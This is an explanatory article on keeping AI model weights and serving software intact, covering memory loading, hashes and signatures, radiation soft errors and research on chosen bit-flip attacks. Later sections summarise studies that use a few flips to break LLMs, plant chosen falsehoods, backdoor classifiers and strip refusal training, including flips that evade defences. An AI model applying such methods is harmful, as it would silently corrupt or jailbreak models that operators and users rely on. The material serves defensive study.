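# Integrity of AI software and data against memory corruption, hacking and hardware damage

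## What has to stay intact for an AI model to run as built?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that other software loads into memory and computes with. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. Integrity means that the weights and surrounding software change only when authorized people change them. A stray particle can violate it by accident, by flipping one binary digit in a memory chip, and an intruder can violate it deliberately, by replacing software the model depends on. Either way, the model may start to behave differently even though nobody has retrained it.

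### From the weight file to the answer

Suppose a chatbot runs on a server with one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern AI). Integrity matters even before a user types a question, starting when the operator starts the server and the software reads the weights from disk.

A common format for weight files is safetensors, which the AI company Hugging Face designed. According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, a file starts with eight bytes that hold the length of a header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor (a block of weights) with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. Safetensors replaced an older format, pickle, whose files could carry code that ran on loading. The *Safetensors* page from PyTorch, a popular library for building models, says the newer format has no executable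 content. A tampered safetensors file can therefore give a model the wrong weights, but it cannot start a program on the server unless the loader has a bug.

The weights then have to get into memory. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, maps the file into memory, loads the tensors into main memory, and transfers them to the GPU's own memory, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time. Mapping gives the file's contents memory addresses, so that a program can read them as though they were already in memory while the operating system fetches them from disk on demand. The operating system keeps what it fetches in the page cache, an area of main memory for file contents. The loader then initialises GPU memory either directly from the mapped weights or through a temporary buffer, according to *UMLoad* (2026).

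So the same weights can exist in three or four places at once, and anyone who wants to protect them has to specify which copy. On an ordinary server, only the copy in GPU memory affects the answers. The details vary with the loader, because engineers keep redesigning this step for speed. *InstantInfer* (2026) proposes moving the file to the GPU in equal chunks, assembling the tensors there and discarding each chunk once its tensors are complete. For machines where the GPU can read main memory, *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) proposes skipping the second copy and having the GPU compute directly from the page cache.

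Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes what happens next. Before any question arrives, the software may compile the model into faster code. It also reserves GPU memory for intermediate results and, unless the operator turns this off, records sequences of GPU work to replay later. When a question arrives, the software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, each with a number), queues the request and copies the inputs from main memory to the GPU. The GPU's arithmetic units then multiply and add using the weights, layer by layer. This produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks one token based on these scores, appends it and repeats the process. It also turns the tokens back into text for the user.

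Running an AI model involves several programs, even on one machine. According to vLLM's documentation, a typical server with four GPUs runs six processes: one to receive requests, one to coordinate the work and one worker for each GPU. These processes run on top of further layers of software.

| Software | What it does | When the request depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | Sets the order of operations: which weights multiply which inputs | At every token |
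| Shared libraries | Supply ready-made routines, such as matrix multiplication, that many programs load from common files | Whenever the model code calls such a routine |
| Compiler | Translates model code into instructions for a particular chip | Before release, and sometimes again at start-up |
| GPU driver | Allocates GPU memory and passes work to the GPU | At loading and at every token |
| Operating system | Reads files, shares out main memory and keeps programs apart | Throughout |
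| Firmware | Starts and controls a device before the operating system runs | From power-on |

A change in any of these layers can alter the model's answer, even though most of them are not specific to AI and the people who trained the model usually wrote few of them.

### Integrity, secrecy and availability

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions of *integrity* from government documents. A typical one is the property that data have not been altered in an unauthorised way since they were created, transmitted or stored. Only some of the definitions explicitly mention accidents. It makes sense to include accidents for an AI model, because a change to a weight is unauthorised whether a cosmic ray or a hacker causes it.

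*Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes confidentiality, integrity and availability as the three pillars of information security. A thief who copies a weight file breaches confidentiality, but the model's answers don't change. A power cut ends availability but leaves the weights unchanged. Someone who changes a few weights on a running server breaches integrity without leaking secrets or stopping the service, so alarms for leaks and outages may not go off while the model gives wrong answers.

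Encryption mainly protects secrecy, so integrity needs a separate check. With some encryption methods, an attacker who cannot read a file can still flip a bit in the encrypted version, and the same bit will be flipped when the file is decrypted.

The standard terms for what goes wrong come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause, an error is the resulting wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service that users receive deviates from the correct one. If a particle strikes a memory chip and flips a bit in one of a model's weights, the strike is the fault, the altered weight is the error, and any resulting wrong answer to the user is a failure.

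Avižienis and colleagues give two reasons why many errors never cause a failure. The system may contain redundancy, planned or unplanned, that absorbs the error, or it may never use the incorrect part of its state, sometimes because it overwrites that part first. Both can happen in a language model. A flipped bit in a buffer does no harm if the next request overwrites it before it is used, and a tiny change in one weight among billions may leave every answer unchanged. Experiments are needed to measure how often errors are harmless.

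The same paper divides faults by origin. Natural faults, such as worn-out circuits and radiation, involve no human action. Human-made faults may be honest mistakes or malicious acts, and malicious acts can take place while developers build the system (a hidden trapdoor in the code, for instance) or while the system is in use. One example is a person who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let software get past security limits. The flipped bits can look just like those from a cosmic ray, but a person chose to cause them. Because radiation hits bits at random, an engineer can estimate how often it will hit one that matters. A low rate of random damage is weak evidence of safety against attack, though, because an attacker looks for the bit that matters and can try again after a miss.

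### What a hash or a signature proves, and when

The usual way to check a file is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from one letter to a weight file of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits. The letters "a" and "c" are stored as 01100001 and 01100011, which differ in a single bit, but their SHA-256 hashes begin ca978112 and 2e7d2c03. Flipping one bit in a large file changes its hash just as thoroughly. Cryptographers know of no practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

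Suppose a laboratory publishes a weight file and lists its hash on the download page. A user can rule out a damaged download by checking that the hash of their copy matches the listed one. But an intruder who controls the page can replace both the file and the hash, and the hashes will still match.

A digital signature fixes that weakness. The laboratory produces the signature by combining the file's hash with a private key, a secret number that only the laboratory holds. Anyone can check the signature against the file with the matching public key, but nobody can make a valid signature for a different file without the private key. This works only if the user got the public key from somewhere other than the intruder's page.

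NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry defines a signature check as assurance that the data have not changed since someone created the signature. If sabotage during training or a faulty disk corrupted the weights before then, they still pass the check.

When a loader verifies a signature, it checks only the bytes it reads at that moment. The weights then stay in GPU memory for as long as the server runs, possibly weeks, and the signature check does not cover later changes to that copy. If a bit in memory flips on the second day, the file on disk is unchanged, so hashing it again will not reveal the error. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. Secure boot, which checks the signatures of start-up software, leaves a similar gap after start-up.

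The gap matters more in a language model than in a program that reads its data once. Gordic notes that the GPU has to read all the weights again for each step of generation, which produces only one token per request. A weight that changes after the model is loaded is therefore used to compute every later answer for every user of that server, until somebody reloads the model or the bit changes back.

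When the GPU works directly from the page cache, as in the design of *The Ingestion Tax*, a flipped bit in a cached page would affect the model. A program that hashed the file again would probably read the same damaged page, so the check would correctly fail. But the operating system may drop pages that it has no record of anyone modifying and read them again from disk. This would replace the damaged page with a sound copy, and anyone who investigated afterward would find nothing wrong.

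Operators can check a library's signature before loading it, but its instructions can still be corrupted in memory afterwards, like any other data. Software that compiles a model at start-up also generates new instructions, which the publisher's signature doesn't cover. Operators can trust these instructions only if they trust the compiler and everything it read.

### Where the concern came from

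Engineers were dealing with accidental memory corruption long before modern AI. In the late 1970s, random errors appeared in a memory chip that Intel had introduced in 1974. The chips were not broken, and a flipped bit would hold its value once rewritten. May and Woods (1979), in *Soft Errors in Dynamic Memories*, traced the errors to alpha particles from small amounts of uranium and thorium in the packaging. Rauch, in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits*, attributes the contamination to the Colorado plant that made Intel's ceramic packages, which was using water polluted by uranium mine tailings upstream.

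Purer materials could deal with that source, but cosmic rays were harder to keep out. The physicists James Ziegler and William Lanford predicted in 1979 that cosmic rays would cause errors in computer memories on the ground, and Rauch dates the first experimental evidence of this to 1994. But the bit flips recorded on a supercomputer at Los Alamos in 1976 fit the rate that neutrons from the atmosphere would cause, according to an abstract reproduced in *Influence from the stars on supercomputer memories first discovered in Cray-1 SN1* (2023).

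Memory makers then greatly improved their designs. Ziegler estimated in *Trends in Electronic Reliability*, a review from the early 2000s, that the error rate per bit of ordinary main-memory chips had fallen about a millionfold in 15 years. By his example, 32 megabytes built from chips of around 1985 would have an error about every eight hours, while the same amount in newer chips might go a century without one. But AI servers hold far more memory, and at one error per century for every 32 megabytes, 64 gigabytes would have one about every 18 days. This calculation uses an old figure and leaves out the error-correcting codes (extra bits that let hardware repair small errors) common in server memory, but it shows why errors that are rare in a single chip may not be rare across a data centre.

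The link between hardware errors and dangerous AI came much later. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, from the environment or from within the system). Hardware errors get one short paragraph under environmental causes after deployment, one of the eight resulting pathways. Yampolskiy notes that manufacturing defects or cosmic rays occasionally flip individual bits, and he imagines a system in which a single bit marks it as friendly. If that bit flipped, the system would become unfriendly. He calls this "highly unlikely" but argues that its probability is not zero, so designers should address it.

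This is a thought experiment with no measurements behind it, and it assumes a very convenient design. In present-day language models, good behaviour emerges from a great many weights together, not from a single switch. Yampolskiy's treatment of deliberate attacks holds up better. He describes a hacker who flips the sign in a system's fitness function (the formula for what the system tries to achieve), so that a program meant to cure cancer tries to maximise the number of cases. In common number formats, the sign is a single bit. He considered malice a much graver problem than accident, and his main argument concerned AI that people build to be harmful from the start.

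*The AI risk repository* (2024), a large database of AI risks, used the paper's taxonomy as the starting point for its own classification by cause. Evidence about bit flips, however, had to come from experiments in which researchers flipped bits in real models and observed the effects.

### Three ways to alter a running model

The first is to change the data. The weights are the obvious target, but a running server also holds other data that shape its answers, including the settings for choosing tokens and the intermediate results that the software saves while it reads a prompt. vLLM reuses these results when a later prompt begins with the same text. Gordic explains that it finds them using a hash of the prompt's tokens and some labels, not of the saved results themselves. If a bit flipped in the saved results, the lookup would still succeed, and the next request with the same opening would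 use the damaged results.

Even if every weight is correct, a change to the code alters what the machine does with them. Someone can replace a library before the server loads it or alter instructions in memory afterwards. A hostile library running inside the server's process could also do more than a damaged weight can. It could rewrite the weights or edit answers before the server sends them, and it could do so only for certain users.

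Sound code working on sound data can still produce a wrong result if the chip miscalculates. Avižienis and colleagues note that microprocessor makers keep finding design faults throughout a product's life and publish them in lists of errata; other faults arise from defects in a single chip or from wear. An attacker can also cause errors, for instance by disturbing the power supply. Hashes and signatures cannot detect these errors, even if the operator checks them continuously, because the stored model and software are unchanged. Unless some part of the system repeats or tests the calculation, the server passes on the wrong result like any other.

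## How much can one flipped bit change a model?

One flipped bit can leave every answer unchanged, or it can make a model with billions of weights produce nonsense. The outcome depends mostly on the bit's position in its number and on which weight that number represents.

### How a computer stores a weight

Most language models store their weights as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign. A few more give the exponent, the power of two that sets the number's rough size, and the remaining bits give the fraction, which fills in the finer digits. FP16, a 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. Apart from a few special cases, its value is

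±(1 + fraction/1024) × 2^(exponent − 15)

A weight of 0.5 has a fraction of 0 and an exponent of 14 (01110 in binary). Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 30 (11110) and the weight to 32,768 (2^15). Flipping the lowest fraction bit instead changes the weight to about 0.5005. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) uses this example to introduce its search for harmful bits.

BF16 also has 16 bits but gives 8 of them to the exponent and only 7 to the fraction, so it represents a much wider range of numbers less precisely. The wider range also makes the worst flip much worse, turning the same 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

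INT8 stores each weight as an 8-bit whole number, which is multiplied by a step size that many weights share. Developers convert models to such formats to save memory, a process called quantisation. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 is stored as 5. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 5 into −123 and the weight into −1.23. No single flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps, which is 1.28 in this case.

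| Format | Original weight | Stored bits | After the most damaging flip | After flipping the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 0 01110 0000000000 | 32,768 | about 0.5005 |
| BF16 | 0.5 | 0 01111110 0000000 | about 1.7 × 10^38 | about 0.5039 |
| INT8, step 0.01 | 0.05 | 00000101 | −1.23 | 0.04 |

In both floating-point formats, the top exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2. Most weights in a language model are far smaller than that, so flipping this bit almost always enlarges them. When the bit is already 1, the flip shrinks the number: an FP16 weight of 4 would drop to about 0.00006. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in gradients, the correction signals that training uses, and proposes scaling small gradients up so that a flip would shrink them. In weights between 1 and 2, the flip sets all the exponent bits to 1, a pattern the formats reserve for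 infinity and for "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation.

### How one bad number spreads

A layer of a language model multiplies a list of input numbers by a grid of weights, each of which connects one input to one output. If the FP16 weight that changed from 0.5 to 32,768 multiplies an input of 0.1, it adds about 3,277 to its output instead of 0.05. The layer's other outputs are still correct.

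The healthy numbers don't stay useful for long, because language models regularly normalise their intermediate results by dividing a whole list of numbers by its typical size (the root mean square). In a list of 4,096 numbers, all around 1 except for the corrupted 3,277, the typical size is about 51. Normalisation therefore shrinks each healthy number to about 0.02 and leaves the bad one at 64. The next layer uses this list to compute all its outputs, so the bad number affects all of them. Most designs also add each layer's result to a running total that all later layers read, which carries the error further.

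BF16 can fail even more completely. Normalisation squares the numbers, and the square of a value like 10^37 is too large for the usual number formats, so the software records it as infinity. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the next layer receives no information about the user's question.

The error also spreads over time, because the model treats any wrong token it produces as part of the text it has to continue.

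Models can also dampen errors. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits in the intermediate results of three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, flips in any of the first 29 of its 32 blocks of layers left accuracy on a set of science questions between 81.3% and 82.2%. Flips in the last three left it slightly lower, at 80.2% to 80.4%. Huang and colleagues think that later layers correct some of the damage, and that too few layers remain to correct errors near the end. They also found that the down-projection, a grid of weights that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, was the most fragile part of the final block. They suggest this is because compression concentrates an error, while expansion dilutes it.

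In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) found the opposite pattern. Twenty chosen flips in the first layer of an image classifier called VGG16 reduced it to guessing, but with 20 chosen flips in the last layer, it still scored 84.6%. They concluded that errors grow as they pass through more layers, but warned that this might not hold for other designs. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because VGG16 has no running total between layers and the flips were chosen to do harm. Together, they mean that there is no general rule about whether early or late layers need more protection.

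### Why most random flips do little

Flips in most bit positions are fairly harmless. Ten of the 16 bits in an FP16 number belong to the fraction, and flipping one of them changes a weight by at most half its value. Many weights also matter very little. Earlier work cited in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) found that developers could remove 30 to 50% of a model's weights without retraining it. Even if a flip slightly changes the scores for the next token, the same token will usually still have the highest score.

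Huang and colleagues measured the average effect of a single simulated flip across 13 sets of test questions. When they flipped a random bit in a weight as the model began to read a prompt, average accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on the science questions and from 42.4% to 38.2% on programming tasks. Long answers give a damaged weight more chances to cause a mistake, which may explain some of the difference.

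These averages combine many harmless flips with a few very bad ones. On yes-or-no questions, Phi normally scored 84.0%. A flip in the top exponent bit of an intermediate result cut this to 62.8%, while flips in every other position left it above 80%. If flips land evenly on all 16 positions, the top exponent bit alone would lower the average by about 1.3 points, which matches the average loss that Huang and colleagues measured for random flips of this kind. So a random flip in an FP16 model usually does little harm, but has roughly a one in 16 chance of causing serious damage.

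Accuracy can also miss some of the harm. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found that random faults did more damage on tasks that needed more complex reasoning. After inspecting the generated text, they concluded that language models are "not truly resilient" to random flips, even where overall accuracy suggests they are. Huang and colleagues noticed that a damaged DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese.

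### How researchers find the bits that matter

An attacker can choose which bits to flip. Before 2019, attacks on stored weights mostly targeted floating-point models, which are easy to break. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough to ruin ResNet-18, a well-known image classifier. Quantised models were much harder to damage. In an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, 100 random flips reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

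Rakin and colleagues used gradients to look for better bits to flip. A gradient shows how much the model's error would change if a weight changed slightly. Training software uses it to adjust weights to reduce the error, but an attacker can use it to increase the error. Their method ranked the bits in each layer by gradient and tested the top candidate from every layer on a sample of images. It kept the flip that raised the error most, then searched again. Testing was necessary because a gradient only describes the effect of small changes, and a flip can change a weight by a large amount.

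With 13 flips chosen in this way, out of about 93 million bits, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 0.1%, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. A random flip has about a one in seven million chance of hitting one of those 13 bits. ResNet-50 has about twice as many weights but needed only 11 flips.

Later work on language models helps explain why so few bits can matter so much. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that setting a single "super weight" to zero could make a model about a thousand times worse at predicting text and reduce its accuracy to guessing. This shows that a model can collapse without any number becoming enormous, although setting a weight to zero isn't the same as flipping a bit.

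Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had identified. In one of them, OLMo-7B, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. They also removed the largest weights from five other models, with no measurable effect. A large weight is therefore not necessarily critical. A weight seems to matter when it produces unusually large intermediate results, called outlier activations, that the rest of the model depends on. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest activation spikes for all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tried.

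### One flip in a language model

Guo and colleagues asked whether a single flip could ruin a language model without creating an extremely large number. Huge values are easy to spot and can crash the software, which would alert the operator. So they considered only flips that kept the weight within the range of values already in its layer. They scored each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change such a flip could cause, then tested the 100 most promising flips one at a time.

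They tried this on seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, using two tests. One was MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The other was SST-2, in which the model labels sentences as positive or negative, so guessing gives 50%. They counted a bit as critical if flipping it alone lowered accuracy below the guessing level. The table shows their results on MMLU.

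| Model | BF16: accuracy before and after | BF16: critical bits found | INT8 weights only: accuracy before and after | INT8 weights only: critical bits found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 53 | 48% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 15 | 71% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 8 | 63% → 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 38 | 67% → 5% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68% → 0% | 52 | 69% → 0% | 2 |
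| Gemma 3 12B | 72% → 0% | 22 | 64% → 4%, after five flips | none |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 40 | 79% → 8% | 2 |

One flip was enough in every BF16 model on both tests. When Guo and colleagues could only flip INT8 weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on both tests and Qwen3-4B on SST-2. On SST-2, Gemma needed seven flips, which lowered its accuracy from 98% to 43%, and Qwen needed three.

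However, INT8 models usually keep some numbers in BF16, including those that control normalisation, because these take up little memory. When Guo and colleagues also allowed flips in those numbers, a single flip was enough in all 14 cases. They consider this test more realistic because an attacker would find both kinds of number in a running model.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing. Guo and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so a model that stopped producing valid options would score zero. This is a more likely explanation than the models having learned to avoid the right answer. The damage also carried over to other tasks. Flips chosen using MMLU reduced Llama 3.1 and Qwen3-8B to 0% on SST-2 and on school mathematics problems, though the models still scored 32% and 41% on a set of easy science questions.

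Each measurement in the table used only 100 test questions. Guo and colleagues reported the best of three runs, so the table shows what an attack can achieve, not what it typically achieves. The true number of harmful bits could also be much higher than the counts of critical bits, because the search tested only 100 candidates at a time and excluded flips that would take a weight outside its layer's normal range. Most flips of the top exponent bit were excluded for this reason.

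Protecting the most vulnerable part of a model may not help much. In Llama 3.1, many of the critical bits were in the down-projection of a single early layer. Down-projections are also the type of component that Huang and colleagues found most fragile and that contained most of the largest weights in the OLMo models. But when Guo and colleagues excluded that early layer's down-projection from their search, they still found 18 critical bits, mostly in the down-projection of a neighbouring layer.

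### Whether a harmful position carries over

Developers often build new models on top of existing ones. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, usually contains a language model that someone else has published. An attacker could study the published model and then target the same bit positions in a product built on it, without seeing the product's weights.

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested this with three language models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B) and nine vision-language models, three built on each language model. They took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each of five existing methods for choosing bits, and flipped them one at a time in an INT8 version of the affected weights. They then flipped the bits at the same positions in the vision-language models without a new search.

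Bit positions that were harmful in one model were usually also harmful in models built on it. The AttentionBreaker method chose 64 bits in Mistral-7B, and 62 of them cut accuracy by at least half when flipped. In the vision-language models built on Mistral, 62 or 63 of the same 64 positions had that effect.

Only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 bit flips halved the accuracy of the language model Llama-2-7B, but all 64 did so in the vision-language models. Differences between the tests explain at least part of this gap. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1% on four-option questions, so falling to random guessing would cut its accuracy by slightly less than half. The vision-language models answered open questions, where guesses are almost never right. Most of the flips still badly damaged Llama-2-7B, since 61 of the 64 pushed its perplexity above 1,000.

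The number of damaging bits found depended heavily on the search method. The search by Rakin and colleagues found 44 bits that halved accuracy in Mistral-7B but none in Llama-2-7B. One of the two methods that needed no text data found one such bit in Mistral and none in the other two language models. A different search may therefore find such bits in a model where an earlier one found none.

Wang and colleagues also found that some flips made a model give the same output, often a line break or a blank, to more than half of all questions. An operator who tracked only average accuracy could easily miss some of these flips. At least 14 of the flips that Rakin and colleagues' method selected in Llama-2-7B had this effect but reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. In most of these cases, the repeated answer was "A".

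### Does size, quantisation or architecture protect a model?

Size doesn't seem to protect against chosen flips. Guo and colleagues found 53 critical bits in the smallest model, 15 in Qwen3-4B and 40 in the BF16 version of Qwen3-14B, so there is no clear trend. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B collapsed after one flip, while the 13-billion-weight version needed 12. But Mistral-7B needed 24, so the family of model seems to matter more than its size. The largest model in any of these experiments had about 42 billion weights, so it's unclear how far the results apply to the much larger models that leading companies run.

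Quantisation helps against random flips because it limits how much a flip can change a weight. Huang and colleagues ranked quantised integers as the most robust format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Quantisation protects much less against deliberately chosen flips. Rakin and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of bits per weight and the number of flips their attack needed. Almalky and colleagues agree that random corruption doesn't disrupt language models, but they broke 8-bit models with at most 16 chosen flips.

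Some architectures tolerate flipped bits better than others. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, or experts. A damaged expert has no effect when the router doesn't use it. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a random weight flip early in processing lowered such a model's score on the science questions by 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for a smaller model from the same series without experts. Random flips rarely hit the router, which held less than 0.1% of the weights, but it was very sensitive to them, and an attacker could target it.

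Google's Gemma models also resisted bit flips better than most. Wang and colleagues tried five methods on Gemma-2-2B. Four found no bit that reduced its accuracy by even a tenth, and the fifth, from Rakin and colleagues, found only three that halved it. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because Gemma has different outlier activations, but they haven't tested the explanation. The advantage may be limited to INT8. Gemma 3 12B was the hardest model for Guo and colleagues to break in that format, but in BF16 they found 22 bits that could each break it on MMLU.

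Researchers simulated all the flips in these experiments in software, so they could change any bit they chose. In real memory, error-correcting codes can repair many single flips, and an attacker who causes flips physically can usually change only certain bits in a given chip, each in only one direction. The search in *DeepHammer* (2020), an attack designed for real memory, therefore checked every candidate flip against a map of the flips possible in the chip and skipped those that didn't match.

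## Can chosen bit flips make a model harmful rather than broken?

If a model suddenly gets every question wrong, its operator will soon notice and reload it. An attacker could do more harm with a model that still seems to work but makes mistakes, repeats a chosen falsehood or helps with requests it used to refuse. Researchers have produced all three outcomes with at most 100 bit flips. One team claimed in 2025 that a single flip can turn a chatbot malicious, but the evidence is much weaker.

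### Gibberish and fluent mistakes

Gibberish is the easiest outcome to cause with bit flips. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, tested an earlier attack called GenBFA on five language models with 3 to 32 billion weights, flipping 50 bits in the 8-bit version of each and 100 bits in the 4-bit version. Every model then scored 0% on reading comprehension, school mathematics and trivia. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, Llama 3.1 8B replied with scraps of code and stray words from other languages.

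Xu and colleagues wanted damaged models to give wrong answers in ordinary language. They flipped the same number of bits as before but chose different ones, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate from 0 to 100 how natural each reply sounded. The table shows their results for the 8-bit models.

| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Trivia accuracy | Naturalness of mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.3% → 12.3% | 66.2% → 10.8% | 78.1 → 60.5 |
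| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.7% → 7.6% | 74.8% → 12.6% | 66.0 → 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.0% → 8.7% | 70.9% → 8.9% | 83.4 → 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 83.2% → 0.0% | 74.7% → 4.4% | 91.2 → 60.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 94.7% → 9.1% | 78.5% → 6.2% | 83.8 → 61.2 |

The models lost most of their accuracy, but it's less clear that their answers would fool anyone. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to score replies very leniently and to ignore whether they were correct or coherent. Their instructions allowed a score between 60 and 80 for text with clear grammatical errors, or even for meaningless text with some recognisable words.

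The examples are mixed. The damaged Llama 3.1 8B named Mauna Kea in Hawaii as the tallest mountain, a believable answer and even a defensible one if you measure from the sea floor. But when asked for the boiling point of water, it said it was looking for a simple answer and hoped for "something like 0.7C or 1.2C".

Believable mistakes would be hard to trace to an attack, because undamaged language models also state falsehoods confidently. However, heavy damage doesn't normally seem to produce such mistakes. When Xu and colleagues searched for bits to flip without requiring the model's text to stay fluent, the same Llama model's mathematics accuracy fell to zero and its naturalness score fell to 8.5.

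### Answers the attacker chose

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, who had earlier broken language models with single bit flips, tried in *TFL* (2026) to make three models give particular false answers to two questions. They wanted Qwen3-8B to name William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, as the first, and the other two models to name John Adams. They wanted all three to name Chimborazo, a mountain in Ecuador, as the world's highest mountain.

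The attack succeeded on both questions in every model, with 3 to 14 bit flips. Guo and colleagues tested the damaged models on other tasks to see what else had changed, but they didn't report scores from before the attack. Xu and colleagues had tested the same three models undamaged, which allows a rough comparison for the 8-bit versions.

| Model | Flips | Mathematics: undamaged, then after the attack | Trivia: undamaged, then after the attack |
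|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 | 65.7%, 65% | 74.8%, 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 76.0%, 81% | 70.9%, 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 83.2%, 65% | 74.7%, 52% |

The two teams' tests clearly differed, since the attack is unlikely to have improved Qwen's mathematics. Guo and colleagues also turned off DeepSeek's step-by-step reasoning, which may explain its lower mathematics score. But trivia scores were about a third to a half lower in all three models. The flips probably damaged the models' recall of many facts besides the two that Guo and colleagues meant to change.

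The number of flips needed also depended on the falsehood. In the BF16 version of Qwen, one flip was enough to make the model name Harrison as the first president. Making it answer "Sakiko", a Japanese given name unrelated to the question, took eight. When Guo and colleagues combined Sakiko with an invented "Mount Anon", they needed 32 flips, and trivia accuracy fell to 32%. It seems much easier to make a model give a false answer that was already somewhat likely than an arbitrary one. They tested only these two questions and didn't report whether the false answers persisted when the questions were reworded.

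Attackers have more precise control over image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. Their usual goal with classifiers is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* slides (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) give the example of a classifier that labels speed-limit signs as stop signs when the trigger is present.

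Li and colleagues inserted such a backdoor with only one flip. According to the abstract quoted by CISO2CISO, their attack, OneFlip, on average made classifiers give the attacker's label for 99.6% of images with the trigger and reduced accuracy on normal images by 0.06%. OneFlip targets full-precision models, which store weights as floating-point numbers. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) describes a similar attack on quantised classifiers, with an average success rate of 98.9%.

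These results don't show that one flip could give a chatbot a reliable backdoor. A classifier only has to output one wrong label, while a chatbot would have to write a whole harmful answer whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally the rest of the time.

### Models that stop refusing

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024) tried to undo this training in ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. They used 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set, and an AI classifier judged whether each response was harmful.

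Before the attack, the models gave harmful responses to 9% of the prompts on average. After 5 to 25 simulated flips, the average rose to 90%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 98.1%. Their average accuracy on general tests fell only 2.3 percentage points from 61.6%. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, went from 8% harmful responses to 98% after 18 flips.

This attack leaves a model better able to help with crimes than the other attacks on language models do. The model would usually give that help when asked, and people who ask ordinary questions would notice little difference. Someone who runs their own copy of an open model has easier ways to remove its refusals, such as retraining it. Bit flips matter more when someone else runs the model, because the flips could change how it responds to every user until the operator reloads the weights.

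A few flips can have this effect because the model already has the knowledge and writing skills it needs for a harmful answer. The attacker only has to make it answer instead of refusing. Coalson and colleagues measured an internal signal that earlier researchers had linked to refusal, and found that it was almost as strong in the damaged model as before the flips. They suggest that the flips may strengthen the tendency to answer rather than weaken the tendency to refuse.

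Models with more safety training tended to need more bit flips. The Vicuna models, which had only learned to imitate example answers, needed 5 to 20, while models that had also learned from preferences between answers needed 13 to 25. Larger models were no harder to attack.

Coalson and colleagues also found that forcing every weight back into its layer's original range cut the average rate of harmful responses from 87% to 10% in three models. An attacker who expected this defence could raise the rate to 70% by choosing flips that stayed within the range. Another defence asks the model to consider the user's intentions before it answers. This reduced the rate from 89% to 8% in a different group of three models, but new flips chosen with the defence in mind restored it to 89%.

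All these rates depend on the classifier, which can label nonsense as harmful. Coalson and colleagues also adapted an older attack that did not try to preserve the model's abilities. It scored 67% but lowered general accuracy by 15.5 points. Many of its responses just repeated the word "sure", and the classifier counted many of these as harmful, probably because the model hadn't explicitly refused. When the researchers examined responses from their own attack, they found only a few repetitive ones, which still contained harmful material.

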